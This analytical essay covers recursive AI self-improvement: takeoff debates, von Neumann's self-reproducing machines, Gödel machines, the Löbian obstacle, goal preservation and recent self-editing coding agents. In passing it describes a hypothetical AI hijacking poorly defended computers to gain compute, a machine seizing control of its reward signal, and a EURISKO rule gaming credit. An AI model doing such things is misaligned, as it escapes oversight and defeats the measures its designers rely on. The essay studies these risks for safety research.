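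They also disagreed about the historical record. Hanson thought the three transitions increased growth by roughly similar amounts, but Yudkowsky's theory seems to predict that the arrival of humans, as a new kind of improver, should dwarf the other two. Yudkowsky replied that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation. A hundred times as many people did not produce a hundred times as much invention, especially before writing, and he thought farming mattered mainly because it led to cities, specialists and written records. Hanson was measuring population and resource use, while Yudkowsky was interested in how much design work people did, so farming could be a huge change by Hanson's measure and a modest one by Yudkowsky's.

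Yudkowsky gave other reasons why progress might jump even if the effort behind it were steady:

- A *cascade* occurs when one development leads to others of different kinds, as farming led to trade, and trade to debt records and writing.
- A *cycle* is a repeatable step whose output becomes its next input, as when the neutrons from one splitting atom split others.
- An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics.

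Yudkowsky also listed recursion, meaning an AI redesigning its own thinking, and "magic," meaning methods that a more intelligent mind might find and we can't foresee. Cascades, cycles and insights are common in human history, so they can't show that self-improvement is different in kind. Hanson added that insights vary greatly in scope, with many small ones for each large one. Only recursion is supposed to be new, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that we have little experience of it.

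This lack of experience was Hanson's main complaint. He preferred concepts that hundreds of researchers had tested on familiar cases, and he thought Yudkowsky was asking people to trust an untested theory about an unfamiliar case. Yudkowsky replied that a well-tested concept can still leave the important question unanswered. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fits the idea that progress depends on the passage of time as well as it fits the idea that progress depends on how much thinking researchers do. The two ideas lead to different predictions only if researchers start to think faster, which had never happened.

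Hanson was right that Yudkowsky had not tested his theory, but that doesn't make the historical record more informative. If the record can't distinguish between competing explanations, we should be less confident in any forecast, including Yudkowsky's. He argued separately that feeding an AI's output back into its own design would make growth either accelerate sharply or level off, but this argument depends on assumptions about returns that can't be drawn from history.

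### Chalmers and proportional returns

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on comparing growth rates. He uses "AI" for a system at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

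The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible* method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a particular brain into software might have the same limitation. A learning program is more promising, because its designers can improve the way it learns. Even if a program trained to imitate people gets no further than the people it imitates, its designers could train it on results instead, as they have done with programs that play chess and Go far better than any person.

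Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI slightly better than people at designing such systems could then make a successor that surpassed it by a similar proportion. If each system were 10 percent more capable than its maker, capability would grow more than a hundredfold in 50 generations.

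It's hard to say what "10 percent more intelligent" means, but Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, and that tends to bring other important abilities with it. The assumption of proportional returns is harder to defend, because each improvement might be more difficult to find than the last. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in detail, and Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the possible obstacles.

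Chalmers allows decades for each step after the first human-level AI, and he doesn't claim that self-improvement is unprecedented. His argument for superintelligence is therefore compatible with much of what Hanson says about gradual progress. It doesn't require one system to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

### Whether the loop closes by degrees

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that AI would eventually accelerate AI research enormously. But he argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that is great at it. AI would first help research only slightly, then speed it up significantly, and then speed it up a great deal.

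Earlier systems that are nearly as capable would reduce the advantage of any single system. Suppose that one AI makes research 80 percent faster than it would be without AI, and the next makes it twice as fast. If competitors already have the first AI, theSecond gives its owner an advantage of only about 11 percent. Christiano expected earlier systems to affect the whole economy. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He still regarded that as a very fast change, and it would mean that AI transformed the world before superintelligence arrived.

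Yudkowsky replied in *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021) that small changes in a feedback loop can have large effects. He used Turing's example of an atomic pile, where a chain reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits but grows if it causes 1.001. A mediocre self-improver might therefore do very little, even if its design were only slightly worse than that of a successful one. He also objected that Christiano assumed too long a gap in saying that a mediocre self-improver would come "before" a great one. People took about 10,000 years to go from poor tools for thought to the first AI systems, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. Yudkowsky thought that on the timescale of an AI project, the gap might be only a month.

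The chain reaction shows that a gradual change in design can produce a qualitative change in results, but not that the results arrive quickly. In Yudkowsky's own example from 2008, the first nuclear pile reached a factor of 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes. Doubling at that factor takes more than a thousand rounds, which fit into two minutes only because each was so short. If each round were a six-month project to train a new AI, doubling would take over 500 years. Crossing a critical threshold is therefore not enough for a rapid takeoff, which also requires either a factor well above one or very short rounds.

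Christiano's argument is also incomplete, because we can't infer how long intermediate systems will last from the fact that they exist. He expected large gaps between systems to be rare in a field with plenty of money and many competitors, because somebody would notice the opportunity and fill it. That is reasonable for a crowded industry, but less so for a discovery that few people are looking for.

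### What human evolution shows

The best-known evidence for a sudden change is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky noted that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that the two lines separated only a few million years ago. Yet people build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees don't. He concluded that better minds had not become drastically harder to find, since evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to us without needing a brain a thousand times larger or a thousand times as much selection. He also proposed, only as a "light suggestion," that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, after which a small improvement makes a very large difference.

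Hanson said that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that evolution had avoided diminishing returns. He also noted that our ancestors kept the whole advantage of a useful gene because chimpanzees could not copy it, whereas people can copy one another's inventions. This is why the groups that took up farming or industry first did not keep them to themselves.

Yudkowsky had doubts of his own. In 2006, he wrote that there was no evidence that progress had accelerated on the way to the human threshold, and in 2008 he considered the possibility that our ancestors had changed mainly in motivation. If they became more curious and used the same mental power in new ways, we shouldn't expect an AI to make a similar jump, because it might already be using its abilities well at an earlier stage.

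Christiano objected in 2018 that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology and science because evolution was not selecting them for either, rather than because any mind at their level must be. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should get much more out of a modest level of intelligence.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected people for building nuclear reactors either. It selected them for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough for physics and metallurgy. He accepted that progress might look different when developers deliberately aim for generality, which implies that the jump in human evolution might have been less abrupt if general intelligence had been the target from the start.

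Baum's explanation weakens the comparison further. If people pulled ahead mostly because language let them accumulate knowledge, the crucial change was access to what others had learned. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has much of that benefit and can't gain it again, though it may still cross some other threshold.

### What depends on a sudden change

Past growth, when people did nearly all the research, is a poor guide to growth once AI systems do most of it, whether that shift takes a weekend or a decade. A system can also pass the point of self-amplification gradually, and if returns remain proportional, it could still reach superintelligence by the route Chalmers describes.

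But a change that took years would create its own record. Forecasters could see what happened to progress as the AI systems' share of the work rose from a tenth to a half. That would provide the kind of familiar case Hanson wanted for testing theories, and the older record of human progress would matter less.

The claim that one project could outrun the rest of the world depends much more on how suddenly the self-improvement loop closes. Hanson asked why an improvement that one AI discovered would not soon spread to the others. Yudkowsky thought AI programs had such different designs that an improvement to one would rarely work in another. That was a fair description of the field in 2008, but today's language models have much more in common, and a training method that helps one will often help others. If the loop closes slowly, rival projects have time to copy the method or discover it themselves.

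A project could gain a sudden lead even if its AI improved only gradually. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another 50 years to make the changes it had already planned. Such an AI might be good enough at reading machine code to take over many poorly defended computers. It would then have far more computing power without first becoming more intelligent, and might finish the changes in a small fraction of the 50 years.

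The case for finishing safety work in advance depends on how long the intermediate stages last. If systems that are mediocre at improving themselves exist for only a month, AI will still have taken over its own improvement gradually, but researchers will have almost no time to learn from those systems' failures.

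## What a system must know about itself before it can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement is a new kind of process assumes an AI that can read and change the code that does its thinking. If such self-access is hard to get, gaining it might be a threshold, with the AI growing differently before and after. Mathematicians have studied versions of self-access since the 1930s and have shown that a program can obtain its own text quite easily. Knowing which changes to that text would be improvements is much harder.

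### Von Neumann's critical size

In lectures in Illinois in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), John von Neumann noted that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, as machine tools do, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it as well as rules for building it. The opposite seems just as obvious from living things, which produce offspring as complicated as themselves and whose descendants have become far more complicated over many generations.

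Von Neumann concluded that an automaton (a self-operating machine) below a certain critical size can build only simpler automata, while one above it can build others that are equally complex or more so, a process that, "if properly arranged, can become explosive." By complexity he meant roughly how difficult and involved a task the machine can do. He admitted that this idea was vague and counted parts as a crude substitute. He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the critical size, but he had no good estimate and knew that the number would depend on the choice of parts.

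To show that a machine need not build something simpler, he designed one that copies itself. It floats among an unlimited supply of parts such as girders, muscles and switches, and it carries a tape. The machine has three units:

- The constructor follows a tape that describes a machine step by step, and builds that machine. It uses up the tape as it goes.
- The copier turns one tape into two identical tapes.
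- The controller runs the copier, then the constructor, then ties the spare tape to the new machine and cuts both loose.

If the tape describes the copier, the constructor and the controller, the copier duplicates the tape, the constructor uses one copy to build three new units, and the controller attaches the other copy. The result is a second machine with its own tape, which can repeat the process. The machine first copies the tape and then follows it as instructions, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on forever.

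Von Neumann also considered mutations. Suppose the tape describes an extra device as well as the three units. A random change to that part of the tape gives the next machine a slightly different device, which its descendants inherit. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the next machine sterile. A machine above the critical size can therefore pass on an improvement, but it cannot work out which changes would be improvements. Random changes would have to produce one, and the surroundings would have to favour the machines that inherited it.

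### Programs that contain their own text

Self-copying takes far less in software. This program, in the language Python, prints an exact copy of itself:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The final instruction fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. Programmers call such a program a quine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the template to von Neumann's tape and the instructions to the units that copy and use it.

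The quine needs only 41 characters because the Python interpreter contains most of the code needed to print it. How much a system must contain to describe itself depends on what we count as part of the system, just as von Neumann's critical size depends on the choice of parts.

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. For any mechanical procedure that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another, at least one program behaves exactly like the program the procedure turns it into. This means we can write a program as if it already had a complete copy of its own text, to use however we want. If the procedure turns a text into a program that prints that text, the theorem yields a quine. If it turns a text into a program that simulates that text for a limited number of steps, the theorem yields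 a program that simulates itself.

A program can have complete access to its own text without understanding any of it. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, has no model of what its template is for, so it lacks self-understanding in Yudkowsky's sense. Self-simulation comes closer, but a step-by-step simulation normally takes longer than the process it simulates, so a program can't rely on it to predict its own behavior far ahead.

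*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment and could model every detail of it. A real agent is part of the world, so its models have to fit inside the world they describe, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical thing. When it considers rewriting itself, it will usually have to rely on a simplified model of what it is and what it will do.

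### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it after Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design. It works as follows:

1. The designers write an initial program with two parts. A problem solver, which could be any ordinary learning program, deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher looks for improvements.
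2. They supply axioms, which are statements the searcher may take for granted. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also define utility, the machine's measure of success, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These can also propose new code to replace some or all of the machine's present code.
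4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the new code at a particular time has higher expected utility than carrying on with the old code.
5. If it finds such a proof in time, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite everything, including the searcher.

If t is the time of the switch, the machine has to prove that

expected reward after t if it switches > expected reward after t if it carries on.

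The axioms can describe the program that contains them for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem depends on the fact that a machine that keeps its current code also keeps searching, so its expected reward already includes the benefit of any better code it might find later. A proof in favour of switching therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. The comparison also covers the rest of the machine's life, including any further rewrites that the new code makes, so the machine doesn't need a separate procedure for improving its method of improvement, then another for improving that one.

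The theorem compares switching only with letting the present searcher continue, so the new program may not be the best possible. It also requires consistent axioms, and in practice the axioms about the environment need to be true as well. Consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly, and a rewrite that is provably good under them may do harm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some rewrites that would help.

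Some useful proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's routines and takes almost no time to make. The machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating how much reward it will earn. He also imagines an environment where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The machine might then delete its proof searcher to save time, so a rewrite can satisfy the theorem and still end self-improvement.

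The proofs that would matter most are much harder. To adopt a new learning method, the machine would have to prove that the method will earn more reward in its environment than the old program would earn from everything it would otherwise do. Researchers do prove theorems about learning methods, as Schmidhuber points out, but they usually find out how well a method works in practice by trying it.

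Even when a proof exists, the search for it may take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If the machine's language has 50 instructions and the right program is 30 instructions long, that program's share is one part in 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the faster searcher was better. Yampolskiy concluded that such exhaustive search is not feasible in practice. Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep the name but test their changes instead of proving they help.

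### The Löbian obstacle

Some difficulties with proof would remain even with unlimited computing power. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* considers an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then builds another, like a pattern of repeating tiles. The original agent needs a reason to trust the whole series. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why an agent that relies only on proof has trouble finding such a reason.

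Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, especially if the successor will be more capable. Instead, it tries to argue in general that whatever the successor does will be safe, because the successor will do only what it has proved to be safe.

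The argument assumes that everything the axioms prove is true, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents the agent from establishing this. If a set of axioms proves "if this statement is provable, it is true," then the axioms already prove the statement itself. Axioms that could prove this about every statement, including false ones, would therefore prove the false ones too. A consistent agent can't prove in general that whatever its axioms prove is true, so it can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

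The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since strong axioms can often prove that weaker ones are sound. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one. Each generation would be able to prove less, much as von Neumann expected machines below his critical size to build successors with fewer parts.

An agent can still check a particular proof that its successor presents, but it must also trust proofs it hasn't seen if the successor is to act without asking permission each time, and this is harder to justify. The Gödel machine's optimality theorem does not solve this problem, because it applies only once the machine has found a proof. If a rewrite leaves many later decisions to proof, finding a proof that justifies the rewrite may require the same argument that Löb's theorem blocks.

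There are several ways round the obstacle, each with a cost:

- The designers could start with very strong axioms and let each generation use slightly weaker ones. In the simplest version, the series ends when there is nothing left to give up.
- The agent could limit the period over which it has to trust a successor. Zhang and colleagues take this approach by asking only for approximate trust over a fixed number of steps. The agent then has no assurance about harm that appears later.
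- The designers could keep part of the system fixed. A reader's comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an online post about research on tiling, suggests a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, with an AI beneath it that could still become very powerful. The system could not improve the fixed part, and the designers would have to make sure that the AI couldn't get round it.
- The agent could settle for high probability instead of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would in fact preserve their properties. Demski and his co-authors sketch results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility.

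Probability is the closest of these to how engineers already decide what to trust, but small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 99 percent chance of preserving an important property, the property has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. For a 99 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites, the risk in each would have to be about one in 100 million. A system that makes a few large changes could accept a much higher risk per change than one that edits itself constantly.

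### Whether goals survive rewriting

The property that people most want to preserve is usually the system's goal. It matters whether the agent would try to keep its goal, as well as whether it could. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

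An AI whose goal is to clean a river might be able to change that goal to counting to ten. If it judges the change by its current goal, it will leave the goal alone, because the river would otherwise stay dirty. If it judges by the goal it would have afterwards, the change will look excellent, because success would be easy. An AI that doesn't think about the effects of the change at all might make it by accident.

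Schmidhuber's machine is meant to replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This rule protects the goal the designers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. If they defined utility as the total of a reward signal, the machine might do best by taking control of the signal. The rule would not prevent this, because the machine's goal would stay the same, and it would make the designers' mistake harder to correct.

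Wanting to keep a goal doesn't help an agent much if it can't tell how a rewrite will affect that goal. In a program with a separate, readable utility function, the agent can leave that function untouched. In a large neural network, whatever serves as a goal may be spread across billions of weights that also serve other functions. A change that improves the network's planning could then alter its goals without anyone intending it, and an agent with a poor model of itself would not predict this.

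### The introspection-threshold hypothesis

In their preprint of July 2026, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI has its own version of von Neumann's critical size. They call the required ability *introspection*, meaning that a system can simulate its own workings well enough to find and fix faults. They expect errors to accumulate and progress to stall below this threshold, but each round of self-improvement could bring a real gain at or above it.

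Their formal model is a program that recovers its own text e, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the result and then writes a new program, e′. If f stands for the simulation, V for the evaluation and M for the modification, one round is

e′ = M(V(f(e))).

They use Kleene's theorem to prove that such a program can exist. They also prove that it could reach any program text through a finite series of working versions. It could even replace the code that does the rewriting, by storing the new code as data, passing control to it and then overwriting the old code.

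This result means that the program can eventually rewrite any part of itself, but not that it would find an improvement in a reasonable time. In the proof, the program accepts every change and goes through possible texts one by one until it comes to the right one.

Zhang and colleagues prove the result closest to a threshold. They consider a system that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself and still be able to do so afterwards. If such a system works out its own edits and gets no copy of its code from outside, it must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for reading that description, as von Neumann's machine does.

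The proof treats an edit as writing out the whole successor, so the system must be able to reproduce even the parts it doesn't change. But a program can edit one file in place without reading the others. The theorem also applies to systems that can change everything about themselves, and a system might keep improving for a long time while changing only some of its parts.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is also difficult. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it performs well enough. They avoid this problem by judging only what happens within T steps. They also show that replacing the evaluator and modifier with a proof checker and a proof searcher makes the program equivalent to a Gödel machine, with the same guarantee of optimality. Useful proofs would be as hard to find as they are for a Gödel machine.

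The program could reject every change to a safety rule in its own code, but because it can reach any text, it could also rewrite the part that does the rejecting. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the rules enforced from outside, where the program can't write, with a human veto over self-modification and regular external audits. This is consistent with what Everitt and his co-authors found. An agent that judges by its current goals may have no reason to remove a rule that serves them, but a rule inside its own code depends on those goals staying the same.

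The preprint also reviews experiments on language models, with mixed results. Larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are correct. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first model had some private information about itself. But Song and colleagues tested 21 models on questions about language and found that a similar model could predict a model's answers as well as the model itself could. Other studies found that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse.

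Zhang and colleagues call this partial and unreliable self-knowledge "quasi-introspection." They think one cause is that models lack access to their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. There is also no established evidence that deployed models can control their own weights. But they say that their view of current models is an assessment of architecture and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The theorem shows that programs with complete self-reference exist, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network works like one.

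Stalled progress is only weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. A model that revises its answers without outside feedback may stop improving because it has no reliable way to tell which version is right. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also get worse as their training data lose variety, a process called model collapse. Zhang and colleagues accept that this could happen even to a system with a perfect model of itself.

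### Improving networks without a complete self-description

The hypothesis also has to explain how researchers have made neural networks far more capable without a complete description of their own brains, and without understanding most of what the networks' weights do. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and nobody needs to know what a particular weight is for. An AI system can contribute in the same way by writing better training code or choosing better data. It needs a way to make changes and a test that shows which ones helped.

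Zhang and colleagues would reply that these cases depend on outside help. They don't count a model as self-contained once someone gives it access to its own weights, and they would not call the resulting improvement autonomous. They also place blind change, such as random mutation, below the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with von Neumann, who thought a machine above his critical size could pass on random mutations and took the growing complexity of living things as evidence that such a size existed.

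The reply about outside help depends on what counts as part of the system. The system could include a language model, a file of its weights, the code that trains it and the computers that run everything. The file and the code describe the model completely, and the computers can read and run that description. This larger system already has roughly the structure that the theorem requires, though no part of it understands the weights. If only the running model counts as the system, it lacks that structure, but the larger system can still keep improving it.

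The theorem therefore shows at most that a system needs a usable description of itself, which can be as simple as a file. The conjecture that the system needs a faithful understanding of how it works is much stronger, and people have successfully improved networks they don't understand, which is evidence against it.

Understanding could still speed up improvement. Each test of a new training method may require an expensive training run, and a system that could predict the results would waste fewer runs. Trial and error might also stall once the remaining changes are too expensive to test. Yampolskiy considered the field's fundamental open problem to be whether any system can intentionally invent one more capable, and so more complex, than itself. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their threshold is sharp or gradual. Since partial knowledge is already useful, a gradual effect seems more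 likely.

A system may need self-knowledge more to preserve its goals than to improve its abilities. Developers can measure whether a new system solves more problems than the old one, but it is much harder to test how the new system will behave in situations nobody has thought of, especially if it can recognize a test. An AI system might therefore become good at improving its successors well before anyone, including the system itself, can check that they will share its goals.

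## Programs that already rewrite parts of themselves

Programs have been rewriting parts of themselves since at least the 1980s. They test a change and keep it if it does well enough, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would first prove that the change will help. How much they improve depends on what they can change and how the test works.

### EURISKO and its rules about rules

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics with a fixed stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic suggested generalizing any concept with very few examples. AM arrived at familiar ideas such as prime numbers but then produced fewer and fewer interesting results. Lenat concluded that it needed new heuristics for the new concepts it had reached.

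EURISKO, which Lenat described in 1983, stored its heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on. A heuristic for generalizing concepts could therefore generalize another heuristic, or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to discoveries that the program rated highly. Lisp, the language EURISKO was written in, stayed fixed, and Lenat chose the problems.

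The program's best-known success was in the war game Traveller. It designed a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, and Lenat won a national tournament with it in 1981. He won again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules. Between runs of simulated battles, Lenat went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone.

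One of EURISKO's rules gained a high worth without discovering anything. It added its name as a discoverer of other valuable rules and so shared their credit. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why such programs run out of discoveries. AM altered short pieces of Lisp, whose basic operations are close to those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to a meaningful definition often produced another meaningful definition. A heuristic takes much more code, and a small change to it usually produces nonsense. EURISKO worked better because Lenat had divided each heuristic into many small, meaningful parts. But a notation that suits a program's early discoveries may not suit its later ones, so somebody has to design a new notation when that happens. Language models ease this difficulty because they draw on a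 vast amount of human code when they propose a change.

### An improver applied to itself

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built such a system in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They began with a short program, the "seed improver," which takes a piece of code and a measure of its quality, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If I₀ is the seed improver, the improver after round t is

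I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

L is the language model, and û measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to a set of ordinary tasks. In each round, the current improver uses the model to look for a version of itself with a higher û. The method assumes that an improver that works well on ordinary tasks will also work well on improvers.

The model L and the measure û stay the same in every round, so the system changes only the code around the model. The improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. When *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* replaced the measure's source code with an English description, the model found substantial improvements less often.

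### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to coding agents. The agent can change its own Python code, including its tools, instructions and workflow, but its language model stays frozen. An archive keeps every working version so that later cycles can return to any of them.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves a problem if its fix passes tests that the agent did not see while working. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files.

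1. *Choose a parent.* Each agent in the archive has a weight of s/(1 + n), where n is the number of its children that can still edit code, and s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))), with a the share of test tasks the agent solved. An agent that solved 40 percent and has two such children gets a weight of 0.09. One that solved 50 percent but already has nine gets only 0.05. The system picks parents at random in proportion to these weights.
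2. *Diagnose a failure.* A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the record of a task it failed, its attempted fix and the test results. The model proposes one general improvement, such as a tool that can view chosen lines and replace a chosen piece of text, and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. *Make the change.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the edited version becomes the child.
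4. *Test the child.* The child attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. If it solves more than 40 percent of the 60 and ranks among the two best agents so far, it attempts 140 more.
5. *Add it to the archive.* A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that lineage.

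After 80 cycles, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agents had finer editing tools, made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. They also cost more to run than the original, so part of the gain came from spending more computation on each task.

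### What a fixed improver achieves

An agent can get better even if the agent that edits it does not. To measure the difference, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of their system in which the original agent made every edit. The resulting agents could solve more tasks, but they never edited their own successors. Other versions had no archive or always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
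|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The fixed improver produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the gain did not require a better improver. The remaining 10 points on Polyglot are five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with little variation, which makes luck a less likely explanation for that gap. However, the paper gives only one score for the fixed improver.

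A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000, so some of the difference in scores may come from the extra computation.

The share of children that could still edit code is better evidence that the improver improved. It was 51.3 percent in the full system and 32.5 percent with the fixed improver, so the evolved agents broke their successors less often. But a child that still works is not necessarily a better agent, and the same model proposed the changes throughout.

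The version that always edits the best agent follows the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system by Robeyns and colleagues. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes that system as making the best agent the editor in each round. In the comparison above, this approach did hardly better than keeping the original editor.

### Choosing ancestors and evidence

An agent with a high score may have descendants that score poorly. The Huxley Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, therefore chooses a parent according to the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 28 of 40. A is the better programmer, but its clade's success rate is 37 percent and B's is 60 percent, so the machine will usually choose B.

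*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the selection rule in formulas. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution centred near the success rate of the agent's clade, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so an agent with little evidence against it can still be chosen. The system also decides separately when to test and when to edit, and can give a promising agent more tests before editing it.

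According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of a clade's promise would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that promise from a limited number of tests. The language model and the benchmark stay fixed, as in the Darwin machine, and so does the rule for choosing parents.

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley selection rule but gives the agent more evidence for each edit than the earlier systems, which show it one failure at a time. If an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its code, any of the five could be at fault. If it also fails a task that shares only two of those parts, a fault that caused both failures must lie in one of those two. The system can also compare a failed attempt with a successful one by an agent from another lineage.

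Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of a relatively small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the code around the model. The Darwin machine's final score was far lower, but it used an older model and started from 14.2 percent, so we can't tell from these results which method is better. Liu and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation, where the Mendel machine improved faster. But the simulation assumes that extra evidence makes a successful repair more likely, and the advantage depends on the size of that effect.

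Other designs shorten the search or change a different part of the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which writes new tools for itself while working on a task, without a long search beforehand. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which replays past searches to improve its strategy for exploring a problem but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

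### Judges that also evolve

Automatic tests work well for programming, but no such test can measure the quality of a scientific paper. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which judges evolve along with the agents they judge. The system divides its search into periods. During each period, one fixed judge scores all the agents, while rival judges compete on examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by human experts. At the end of the period, the best judge takes over, and the system discards every score that depended on the old one.

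"Best" here means the highest cautious estimate of accuracy, which guards against luck. A judge that got 8 of 10 examples right has a higher success rate than one that got 70 of 100 right, but that may be because a few of its examples were easy. The cautious estimate is about 53 percent for the first judge and about 62 percent for the second.

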